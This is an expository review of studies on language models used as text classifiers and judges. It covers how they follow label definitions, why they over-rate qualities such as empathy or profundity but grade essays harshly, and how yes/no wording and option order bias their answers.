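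Models adopted an unfamiliar meaning much more readily when the examples matched it. When every definition was reassigned but the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new meanings was 0.02–0.03. When the examples also had the new labels, it rose to 0.49–0.70.

A researcher who rewrites a definition should therefore relabel the examples too. Suppose an early version of the humility prompt included a token disclaimer as an example of a humble reply. If the researcher adds the narrow definition and leaves that example in place, the classifier may continue to accept disclaimers. (The balance of yes and no among the examples can also affect the answers, but that is a separate matter.)

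### Where written definitions work

Definitions have a large effect in some ordinary uses, although the audits give a rather bleak picture. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) took three codebooks that economists had written for human coders and used them almost unchanged as prompts. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in chat messages from a game about contributing to a shared fund. The other two grade strategic reasoning in messages from a voting game and a set of coordination games. They use level-k, a scale from behavioural economics in which a level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

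Çelebi and Penczynski varied how much of each codebook the model received. The shortest prompt had a one-line description of the categories. The full text added detailed rules for each category, a description of the game and, for level-k, the theory behind the scale. They tested each version with and without the worked examples from the codebook. The table shows how often GPT 5.4 agreed with the human coders. The second row is the first plus the reported gains.

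| Prompt | Promises | Level-k, voting game | Level-k, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One-line description and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full text, no examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full text and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 82–88% agreement comes from the last row and applies to GPT 5.4. Agreement fell as low as 68% for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The test sets also contained only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which are probably easier to classify than average.

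For level-k, the written instructions raised agreement by more than 30 points. In the voting game, the detailed category rules mattered most. Without them, the theory helped considerably, but the account of the game helped little or even hurt unless the theory was also included. With the rules, the two larger models gained only slightly from the other material, and the two smaller ones did better with less of it. Letting GPT 5.4 reason at length before answering did not make up for missing instructions. In the voting game, the longer reasoning lowered agreement by 11.5 points when the model had only the one-line description and made no significant difference when it had the full text.

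For promises, the full definition added only one point. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that a model can recognise a promise without much help because the concept is so common in ordinary language. But GPT 5.4's labels still differed from the coders' on about a quarter of the messages, which left plenty of room for improvement. Adding the 21 worked examples gained 14 points even when the full definition was already in the prompt. Perhaps the examples showed more clearly than the definition how the coders distinguished a promise from empty talk, or perhaps a description alone could not easily change how the model identified promises.

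In *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism*, Reuver, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested definitions of sexism, a more contested concept. Nine researchers who study sexism each wrote their own definition, chose the best one that GPT-3.5 produced for them, and edited that into a joint version. GPT-4o then used each of the 27 definitions to classify 2,500 texts from five existing datasets. The average F1 was 0.532 with the experts' own definitions, 0.765 with GPT-3.5's and 0.762 with the joint versions.

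Reuver and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the datasets' existing labels, which other people had assigned under other definitions. If an expert's definition was narrower than a dataset's, GPT-4o would score lower by following it faithfully. The experts' definitions were also much shorter, averaging about 34 tokens (words or parts of words) against 120 for GPT-3.5's, so they may have left more to interpretation. The results therefore don't show that GPT-3.5 understands sexism better than the experts do, but they do show that changing the definition can change the scores a great deal, at least for some texts. On a dataset of Reddit posts, the average F1 ranged from 0.397 with the experts' definitions to 0.620 with GPT-3.5's. On a dataset made up largely of tweets and survey statements, all three kinds of definition scored between 0.81 and 0.83.

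### How far the definition departs from ordinary usage

These results are easier to reconcile by comparing each definition with the label's ordinary meaning. "Level 2" has almost no everyday meaning related to strategic reasoning, so the model must get the meaning from the prompt, and a good definition helps enormously. "Promise" has a familiar meaning close to the one the coders used, so a definition adds little. In the audits, the definition contradicts the label's name, and the models mostly fail to follow the definition. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, that definitions helped more in specialist tasks, while models often relied on what they had already learned in general ones.

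Most researchers' definitions lie somewhere between these cases, using a familiar word but shifting its boundary. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on several datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition. They kept the texts and replaced the dataset's definition with one from elsewhere. The models responded to the change in boundary. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or another group identity, produced 7 to 12 percentage points too few positive labels. Broad definitions, such as one that covered any disruptive behaviour in online games, produced 9 to 13 points too many.

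However, the models often failed to correct particular mistakes. Casanova and colleagues first asked for labels using only the name of the property, then supplied the dataset's own definition, examples or both. Across these prompts, the models corrected 34.8% of their original errors, but only 20.8% of those they had made with more than 90% reported confidence. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which no prompt should be expected to fix. But the results suggest that a new definition can shift the number of positive labels in the right direction even if the model still gives some of them to the wrong texts.

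How closely a model's own understanding matches the definition also seems to matter. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models with more similar explanations tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41). Asking a model what it means by "intellectual humility" is therefore a quick first check, but the correlation is moderate, so a model that describes the property well may still label it poorly.

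The models' reported confidence is less useful, because its average stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition came from the right dataset or the wrong one. The scores applied to an answer under the definition in the prompt, and nothing in the prompt showed that the researcher had supplied the wrong definition.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the latest models, because none of the experiments with reassigned definitions used a leading model from 2026. GPT 5.4 made good use of long codebooks, but Çelebi and Penczynski did not test it on definitions that conflict with a label's ordinary meaning.

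### Changing the definition and keeping the name

A researcher can check a particular classifier by changing the definition, keeping the name and seeing whether the labels move. For humility, the two definitions might be:

- **Definition A:** the reply commits to a claim, names a specific way it could be wrong and tells the reader what to check.
- **Definition B:** the reply admits that the model doesn't know the answer and explains what information is missing.

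The two prompts differ only in how they define "intellectual humility". The researcher labels the same 100 replies by hand under each definition, choosing them so that 20 should change from yes to no, 20 from no to yes, and 60 should keep their label. Changes in both directions are important because a prompt that merely makes the classifier stricter would move labels only towards no.

The classifier then labels all 100 replies under each definition. Suppose it gives the correct label both times for 12 of the 20 replies that should change to no, and for 18 of the 20 that should change to yes. It has picked up the new meaning but only partly dropped the old one. If it had used the name alone, it would have given the same answer under both definitions and got none of the 40 right both times.

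A few of the 60 other labels will probably change too. Some of this is noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even on its most predictable setting. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12% of classifications changed over 30 to 50 runs. Running definition A twice shows roughly how many labels change from noise alone.

If too few labels change, the researcher can check that no worked examples still reflect definition A, then run definition B again under a neutral name such as "property X". In one of Mishra and colleagues' tests on protest reports, where the definitions conflicted with both the names and the examples, neutral names raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.22 to 0.48. If the humility labels also improve, the word "humility" was keeping the model from following definition B, and the researcher can leave it out of the prompt.

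## Why models over-affirm appealing properties

A classifier that relies on its own idea of humility could be too strict or too generous, and the invented one in the humility example is too generous. Several studies have found that real models also over-affirm, meaning they say that texts have a property more often than they do. The clearest cases involve qualities people like to see, such as depth, warmth and correctness. But models are harsher than people on some other tasks, so a good explanation has to account for both results.

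### Sentences that only sound profound

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how profound various sentences were, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). Some sentences were grammatical strings of impressive words with no clear meaning, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." Others were mundane remarks or motivational quotations.

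*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on the same sentences. The models rated the profoundness of the empty sentences at 3.70 on average, compared with 2.56 for the human participants. The models still ranked the three kinds of sentence as people did, with mundane remarks lowest and motivational quotations highest.

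Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any rating below the midpoint of 3 as a judgement that a sentence isn't profound. This favours the human participants, because 2 on the scale means "somewhat profound". *Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 81.7% of the original participants rated the empty sentences 2 or higher. Pennycook and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to a general tendency to accept statements as true. The models may therefore share this human tendency and show it more strongly.

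GPT-4 overrated all three kinds of sentence by similar amounts, which suggests it has a low threshold for calling anything profound. Most of the smaller models overrated the empty sentences more than the others, or overrated only the empty ones. Tk-Instruct underrated everything, including the motivational quotations.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues also tried ten prompts. Seven of them asked the model to reason step by step, which did not significantly change GPT-4's ratings of the empty sentences. Two prompts with worked examples lowered those ratings to about the human level without changing its ratings of the other sentences. The examples therefore seem to have helped GPT-4 distinguish the empty sentences from the others, rather than just making it stricter, but they didn't have this effect on the smaller models.

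These results are for 2023 models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on recent ones, so they are best treated as an early example of the pattern rather than a measurement of current classifiers.

### Empathy in mental-health replies

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges with three human experts who had psychiatric training. Both groups rated ten replies to each of 1,000 people seeking support, nine written by language models and one by a human. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and the table gives the average scores for two of these.

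| Judge | Empathy, experts | Empathy, judge | Difference | Informativeness, experts | Informativeness, judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.05 | 4.69 | +0.64 | 4.03 | 3.93 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.96 | 4.78 | +0.82 | 3.95 | 4.41 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.99 | 4.70 | +0.70 | 3.96 | 4.07 | +0.12 |
| o4-mini | 3.99 | 4.57 | +0.58 | 3.96 | 3.82 | −0.14 |

(The experts' averages vary slightly because the comparison leaves out each judge's ratings of replies from its own model family.)

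All four judges inflated empathy much more than informativeness, even though the experts gave the two nearly the same average, which left about as much room to inflate either. Judges can overrate content too. GPT-4o overrated guidance, meaning practical next steps, by 0.77 points. The differences for safety were only 0.12 to 0.25 points, partly because the experts' average was already about 4.7, near the top of the scale. o4-mini's average for safety was 4.97.

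The inflation did less damage to comparisons between the models that wrote the replies. The judges' agreement with the experts about empathy was between 0.84 and 0.91 on a coefficient that ignores a constant shift in scores, but between 0.29 and 0.50 on one that requires the scores themselves to match. Badawi and colleagues warn that the first set of figures is imprecise because it comes from only nine models per judge. Still, these ratings could be more useful for choosing the most empathetic of several chatbots than for estimating how many of a chatbot's replies are empathetic.

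### Wrong feedback on student programs

Empathy is partly a matter of opinion, so the experts may have been too strict. That is less likely in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), where human experts judged whether language models had given valid feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that the student hadn't written.

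Fourteen models then judged the same feedback. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would still be right about 91% of the time.

Such a judge has a d′ of about 1.08 and a c of about −1.21, so it discriminates poorly and also accepts comments too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d′ is almost the same, at about 1.07, while its c is −0.45. It seems to have been stricter than the other judges but no better at telling good feedback from bad.

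Jain and colleagues tested two corrections. One, a "minority veto", rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. They used human labels to choose the threshold of four.

The other correction estimates what share of each model's feedback is valid. It uses the earlier formula for the expected share of yes answers, Hθ + F(1 − θ), with a separate H and F for each judge and a separate θ for each model that wrote feedback. The method finds the values that best fit all the judges' acceptance rates, guided by human labels for a few of the models. With five labelled models, its largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best minority veto.

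This works well for a researcher who only needs a total. It can't identify which comments are wrong, so it wouldn't help a student who receives a wrong comment. It also assumes that a judge's two error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback. That assumption would fail if the judge missed subtle mistakes more often than obvious ones and some models made subtler mistakes than others.

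Even in this study, the errors went in both directions. Human experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate, 17.6 percentage points below the experts' figure, was the largest error by any single judge on the labelled models.

### Where models are harsher than people

When models grade essays, they tend to err in the opposite direction, by being too severe. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the 12 graded more severely than the human reference. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the reference, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below it.

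The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, whose markers may have been lenient. But the result was similar for 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had each scored. All 11 models still available gave these essays lower scores than the raters did, by an average of 12% to 31% of the score range. The two raters differed from each other by about 1%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same tendency on a wider range of texts. In September 2026 they compared ratings from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with seven sets of human ratings of learners' essays, chatbot dialogues, assistant replies and answers to everyday questions. On six of the seven sets, all three models gave lower average ratings than people did. The models used rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, while the human raters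 followed each dataset's own instructions, so some of the difference may reflect conventions that the rubrics left out.

In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged statistical reports it had written and scored most aspects of them slightly lower than human evaluators did. On how well a report explained the limits of its data, it gave 0.75, compared with 0.94 from the humans.

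The age of the models doesn't explain the difference between these results and the earlier ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 date from about the same time as the judges that overrated empathy, and both graded essays harshly. Newer versions weren't consistently harsher or more lenient either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than version 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor.

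Judges that are harsh on average can still be generous to weak texts. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, since some essays were in the weakest fifth only because a human had marked them too low. Sunkavalli avoided this artefact on the English essays by sorting them by one human's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. The judges still squeezed the scores together on two of the four sets of essays, but they didn't on the third, and they spread the scores further apart on the fourth.

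*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided the ends of a scale. This tendency would raise the scores of texts that lack a quality and lower the scores of texts that have it, so its effect on the average would depend on the mix of texts. But it can't explain why the models' average for empty sentences was 3.70, past the middle of the scale, or why the judges moved empathy ratings away from the middle, from about 4.0 to between 4.6 and 4.8.

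### No condition for saying no

The question "Does this reply show intellectual humility?" gives the classifier a property to look for but no criterion for answering "no." A hedge at the end of a confident reply is some evidence of humility, and the question doesn't specify anything else whose absence would require a "no." An essay rubric, by contrast, usually describes what weak work looks like.

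Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested what happens when judges lose their standard. Six configurations of two models graded answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 of the questions, Lin compared three versions of the instructions:

- With the scoring criteria and, where the exam board had published one, the official answer, the judges agreed closely. Their agreement coefficient was 0.880, where 1 means that they are interchangeable.
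- Without the criteria but with the official answer, almost nothing changed. Agreement was 0.888, and scores rose by 0.016 of full marks.
- Without either, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks compared with the complete rubric.

The rise fits the idea that a judge with no standard scores doubtful answers leniently. But the judges also became worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. On the median question, the spread between the six sets of answers shrank to 68% of its original size. It shrank little on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could solve without the official answer, but fell to about a third on questions they could check only against that answer. The official answers' own score fell from almost full marks to 0.957. A judge that can't determine the right answer can evidently score correct answers too low as well as wrong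 answers too high.

Jain and colleagues' judges also had to work out for themselves whether a comment about a program was correct. A judge that accepts every comment it can't fault will accept too many if it is bad at finding errors. This is a plausible explanation for the high acceptance rates, but the experiment didn't test it.

Lin's results are harder to apply to a quality such as humility, which has no official answer. A researcher could at most supply criteria and examples. Lin found that criteria add little when judges already have an official answer, but never tested criteria with that answer withheld, so they may help more without one. The essay questions come closest to judging a quality, and on these the judges gave all six writers nearly the same score, both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, but no human marked them, so we can't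 tell. For the same reason, "inflation" here is relative to the scores under the full rubric, not to a correct score.

This explanation has therefore been partly tested, on exam answers. For the humility question, an explicit criterion would supply the missing reason to answer no, which is that the reply names no specific way it could be wrong, however modest it sounds. A description alone may not be enough. Badawi and colleagues described empathy as the degree of warmth, validation and concern that a reply expresses, and the judges still overrated it. That description covers what to reward but not what should keep a reply from getting a 5. Judges can also pass incomplete reports when their instructions let them decide how much an omission matters, as the later section on necessary conditions discusses.

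### Surface signs in place of the property

A judge may respond to features that usually accompany a property instead of the property itself. For example, profound sentences tend to be abstract, and humble replies tend to contain "might" and "perhaps".

Thomas looked for this in the internal representations of Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, using 200 quotations from writers and philosophers, 200 empty sentences that a program had assembled from templates, and 200 mundane remarks. The model represents each sentence as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. When Thomas reduced this to three dimensions, the most important one mainly tracked how concrete the words were (a correlation of 0.66). The quotations and the empty sentences were about equally abstract, and their points partly overlapped, while those of the mundane remarks were mostly separate.

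In the full space, however, a simple statistical classifier sorted the sentences into the three groups with 98.33% accuracy. So the representation contains information that separates real quotations from empty sentences, and a model that overrates the empty ones may be failing to use it. But the empty sentences all came from one set of templates, so the statistical classifier may have learned to recognise the templates rather than the lack of meaning.

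Thomas didn't ask the model to rate profundity, so the study shows only that abstractness is prominent in the representation, not that it causes high ratings. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that surface features can mislead a judge. Li and colleagues rewrote responses to resemble a reference answer in structure and wording without improving their content, and judges often rated the rewritten versions higher. They designed these edits to fool the judges, so the results don't indicate how often this happens with ordinary texts.

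It isn't known how much surface signs contribute to the inflated empathy ratings. A researcher could find out by adding stock phrases such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this" to replies that ignore what the person said, then comparing how much the judges' and the experts' ratings change.

If surface signs lead models to over-affirm a property, a criterion helps when it requires more than those signs. For empathy, that might be a response to the particular difficulty the person described. A criterion that lists the signs would worsen the problem. For example, "uses cautious language" is explicit and easy to check, but as a test of humility it would accept every reply that hedges.

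### Looking for confirming evidence

People who hold a hypothesis often look for evidence that supports it and neglect evidence that could refute it. Similarly, when a question suggests that a reply is humble, a classifier might find a phrase that fits and stop looking.

This explanation is conjecture for classifiers, since the evidence comes from a different task. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task based on a 1960 psychology experiment. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, is told whether they fit, and repeats. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only 8, 10, 12 will never discover that the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake.

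In the ordinary version of this task, all 11 models proposed more tests that fit their current guess than tests that contradicted it. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode proposed about one contradicting test for every seven that fit its guess. Models that tried more contradicting tests tended to find the rule more often. Instructions to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

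One of these instructions resembles a two-sided criterion because it has the model describe both the numbers that obey the rule and those that don't. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 41% to 60% in reasoning mode but lowered it from 33% to 10% without reasoning. A prompt that defines both "humble" and "not humble" might therefore help some classifiers and hurt others.

Confirmation bias is a loose comparison for classification, because a classifier doesn't choose new evidence and can only give some parts of the text more weight than others. It also doesn't easily explain harsh essay grading, since a judge that looked only for signs of quality should be lenient. Perhaps a rubric that lists faults leads the judge to look for faults instead. If so, the bias depends on which hypothesis the prompt suggests, so a criterion could counter it by asking the classifier to look for disqualifying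 features before it answers. For humility, these could include a claim of certainty about something the model can't know. But a change in the answers wouldn't prove that confirmation bias was the cause, because the new instruction would also tell the classifier more about what humility is.

### Halo

Teachers who like an essay's argument may also give it too much credit for grammar. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality, or of the whole, affects ratings of other qualities. A clear, friendly and well-organised reply might seem humble for the same reason.

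Sunkavalli measured halo in the essay graders. Good writers tend to be good at several things at once, so scores for different aspects of an essay should correlate somewhat. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part due to the essay's overall quality and counted the remaining correlation as halo. When the judges and trained human raters scored the same essays with the same rubrics, the median judge had less halo than the humans. It scored 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on another, against 0.53 and 0.59. An initial comparison had suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as the humans, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. Sunkavalli regards the question of which has more halo as unresolved, because the figures depend heavily on the method.

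Model judges therefore show halo, but these studies didn't test whether it causes over-affirmation. Halo can move a rating in either direction, raising the warmth rating of a cold reply that is otherwise excellent and lowering that of a warm reply that is otherwise poor. It could have inflated the judges' empathy ratings in Badawi and colleagues' data, because the experts rated relevance and safety highly, at about 4.5 and 4.7 on average. But it should then have inflated informativeness too, which the experts rated at the same level as empathy, and two of the four judges rated informativeness slightly lower than the experts did.

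One remedy is to ask about each quality in a separate request. When Sunkavalli did this with six of the cheaper judges, the halo fell for five of them, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. A narrow criterion should also help, because whether a reply names a specific way it could be wrong has little to do with how pleasant it is to read. Li and colleagues warn that a rubric with several criteria can encourage judges to score them all similarly, and that judges may overlook qualities the rubric doesn't mention.

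Separate requests can cause problems when two criteria depend on each other, like those for partial and full explanations on the chemistry exam. Each criterion then needs an explicit boundary.

### Training on human approval

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's replies and training makes the preferred replies more likely. People tend to like agreement and encouragement, so a model trained this way might become more agreeable and encouraging. That tendency might carry over to classification and lead the model to affirm any property that sounds like praise.

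The most direct evidence comes from Herrera-Berg and colleagues, who compared Llama-2 13B with and without RLHF. The version with RLHF gave higher profundity ratings to every kind of sentence. But the version without it also overrated the empty sentences, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from 2023, and one property.

Thomas found that quotations and empty sentences overlapped more in the chat version of Llama-3 8B than in the version without chat training. That result is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because Thomas used internal representations from one version and similarity ratings from the other. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased empty rhetoric and other kinds of disregard for truth in what models write. A model that writes more empty rhetoric may also rate it more highly, but the study did not test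 how models judge text.

The essay results limit this explanation. The chat models that graded essays had also been trained to be agreeable and useful, yet most of them were harsher than the human raters. If approval training does make models generous, the effect must depend on the task. It might be stronger when answering "no" seems insulting to the writer, as it could with empathy or humility, but none of these studies tested that.

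A criterion can make a "no" less of a judgment on the writer. For example, a "no" to "Does the reply tell the reader what to check?" is about the contents of the reply. But a criterion can't undo a model's training, and the previous section showed how poorly some models follow definitions that conflict with what they have learned. The classifier might still prefer the word "yes", whatever the question means, and a clearer definition of humility wouldn't remove that preference.

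## How the answer format biases yes-or-no questions

When a classifier answers "yes" to "Does this reply show intellectual humility?", it agrees with the question's claim, outputs the word "yes" and picks the option that most prompts list first. It could be biased toward agreeing, toward the word "yes" or toward the first option, and each bias would distort the count of humble replies.

Survey researchers have long studied acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Studies of language models conflict even on whether the bias is toward yes or no, partly because testing a single wording can't show whether a model is biased toward a verdict, the word that expresses it, or that word's position.

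### Asking the question both ways

The researcher can begin to separate them by reversing the question and the order of the options. Suppose a classifier with no format bias would label 50 of 100 borderline replies "humble". The invented results below are for a biased one.

| Question | Order of options | "No" answers | Replies labelled humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this reply show humility? | Yes, no | 65 | 35 |
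| Does this reply show humility? | No, yes | 55 | 45 |
| Does this reply lack humility? | Yes, no | 65 | 65 |
| Does this reply lack humility? | No, yes | 55 | 55 |

The classifier answers "no" 10 more times when "no" comes last, so the order moves the count five above or below its average. Averaged over both orders, it answers "no" 60 times to each question. The two questions are opposites, so consistent answers would average 50, and the classifier therefore favors "no" by 10 points. The effects of order and of this preference cancel out in the last column, which averages 50.

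The remaining 10 points could come from a preference for the word "no" or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, because answering "no" also rejects the proposal in every row. To tell these apart, the researcher can have the classifier answer with letters ("Answer A for yes or B for no") and swap the letters half the time. If the classifier still tends to reject, the bias is towards rejection, and if the tendency disappears, the bias came from the word.

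This test assumes that every reply either shows humility or lacks it. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" arguably does neither, so a careful reader might answer "no" to both questions. Extra "no" answers can therefore come from replies like this one as well as from bias.

### Evidence for a preference in either direction

Braun put 37,975 question variants to five models in English, German and Polish. The texts were all legal, although some of the tasks were linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. Each question had a neutral form with two options, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", and several yes-or-no forms. The table gives the English results, with 3,394 questions per form. (The column headings use the clause question to stand for all the tasks.)

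| Model | "Void" in the neutral form | "No" to "Is this clause valid?" | "No" to "Do you agree that it is valid?" | "No" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,476 |

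Braun concludes that in English the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but not in a consistent direction.

The last column makes this conclusion doubtful. Braun compares it with the "void" column and finds more "no" answers for every model except Llama-3.3-70B. But "no" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with the "valid" answers in the neutral form. GPT-4o gave 2,129 "valid" answers in the neutral form but only 1,476 "no" answers. The gap was even larger for the other four models.

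Adding the last two columns gives the same result. A consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions about each text, or 3,394 times in all. GPT-4o's total is close to that, at 3,453, while the other four models total between 2,374 and 2,712, so they leaned towards "yes". If the published counts are labelled correctly, the five models shared a tendency to judge the clause void in every yes-or-no form, whether that required a "yes" or a "no".

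Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models and found that the direction of the bias was not consistent. They used simple questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, and the correct answer to half of them was yes. With no instructions or examples, all four families of models leaned towards "yes" on questions about the properties of things. On questions about a short scenario, three of the four families leaned towards "no". Adding an instruction and two worked examples switched one family from "yes" to "no" on the questions about properties.

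More recent models also differ in which answer they favor. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences such as whether something that will probably happen might happen. They scored each model's bias as its accuracy when the correct answer was yes minus its accuracy when the correct answer was no. Scores ranged from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B, a strong preference for "no", to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which said "yes" to nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these scores describe quick answers.

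### The "no" in moral dilemmas

The best-known report of a preference for "no" is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which tested moral advice by asking about both an action and its opposite. According to 404 Media, people's answers showed an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the gaps for four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

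Huang (2026) separated this effect into parts in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. Huang asked models whether they approved or opposed an action in each of 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied verbatim from Cheung and colleagues. The options appeared in both orders, and other versions replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels.

In the first version of the paper, the bias was large only in Claude models. Claude Haiku scored −0.86, where negative values mean a pull towards "no". A preference for the last option accounted for −0.33 of this, and the word "no" itself for −0.53. Claude Sonnet scored −0.32, split into −0.18 and −0.14. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models scored close to zero. When Huang tested Sonnet with the original wording of the questions, the pull was only −0.12, and balancing the order of the options left +0.01. This suggests that order caused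 most of the effect with that wording, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so a moderate effect of the word remains possible.

In the first version of the paper, Huang found almost no pull towards either verdict once arbitrary labels replaced the words. The revised version covers ten models in 23 configurations and includes an exception. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which resembles acquiescence. The ordinary comparison of "approve" and "oppose" gave only −0.08, so other pulls must have offset this one. But when Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it instead of swapping one verb, the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with confidence intervals that included zero, so it may depend on how the question is reversed.

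Format matters most for borderline cases. Huang describes the probability of an answer as

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's view of the dilemma, estimated from ratings, and m is the shift that the format causes. The smaller s is, the more abruptly the answer changes as θ changes. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model has no view either way (θ = 0), two opposite formats give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If it has a firm view (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%.

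A classifier can therefore seem unbiased just because its test set is easy. Gemini 3 Flash's average format bias was near zero, but only three dilemmas were near its point of indecision, and it may have had two large biases in opposite directions, according to the fitted model. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, also showed little format bias, even though 17 of 18 dilemmas were near its point of indecision. For the four-way comparison, the humility researcher should choose replies that are hard to classify.

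Running the same prompt repeatedly is not a substitute for varying its wording. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only about 10% of the variation Huang found between wordings of the rating question.

### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

Asking for a number removes the words "yes" and "no". *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared ratings with binary answers from five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The models acted as survey respondents and judged 213 news headlines.

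| Answer format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counted as positive | 39.9% |
| K or L, with the meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" (yes or no) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (yes or no) | 59.3% |

The models answered K or L, so a preference for the word "no" can't explain the fall from 39.9% to 24.6%. Having to choose between two categories seems to have made them more negative. Compared with human ratings of the same headlines, the models' numerical answers had no significant overall bias, while their two-way answers leaned negative.

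Lu and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to a preference for answering "no", but neutral headlines may explain some of it. A model could reasonably answer "no" both when asked whether a neutral headline is positive and when asked whether it is negative, and the second "no" would count as a positive judgement. The average of the two rows is 41.3%, close to the figure from ratings, though this may be a coincidence.

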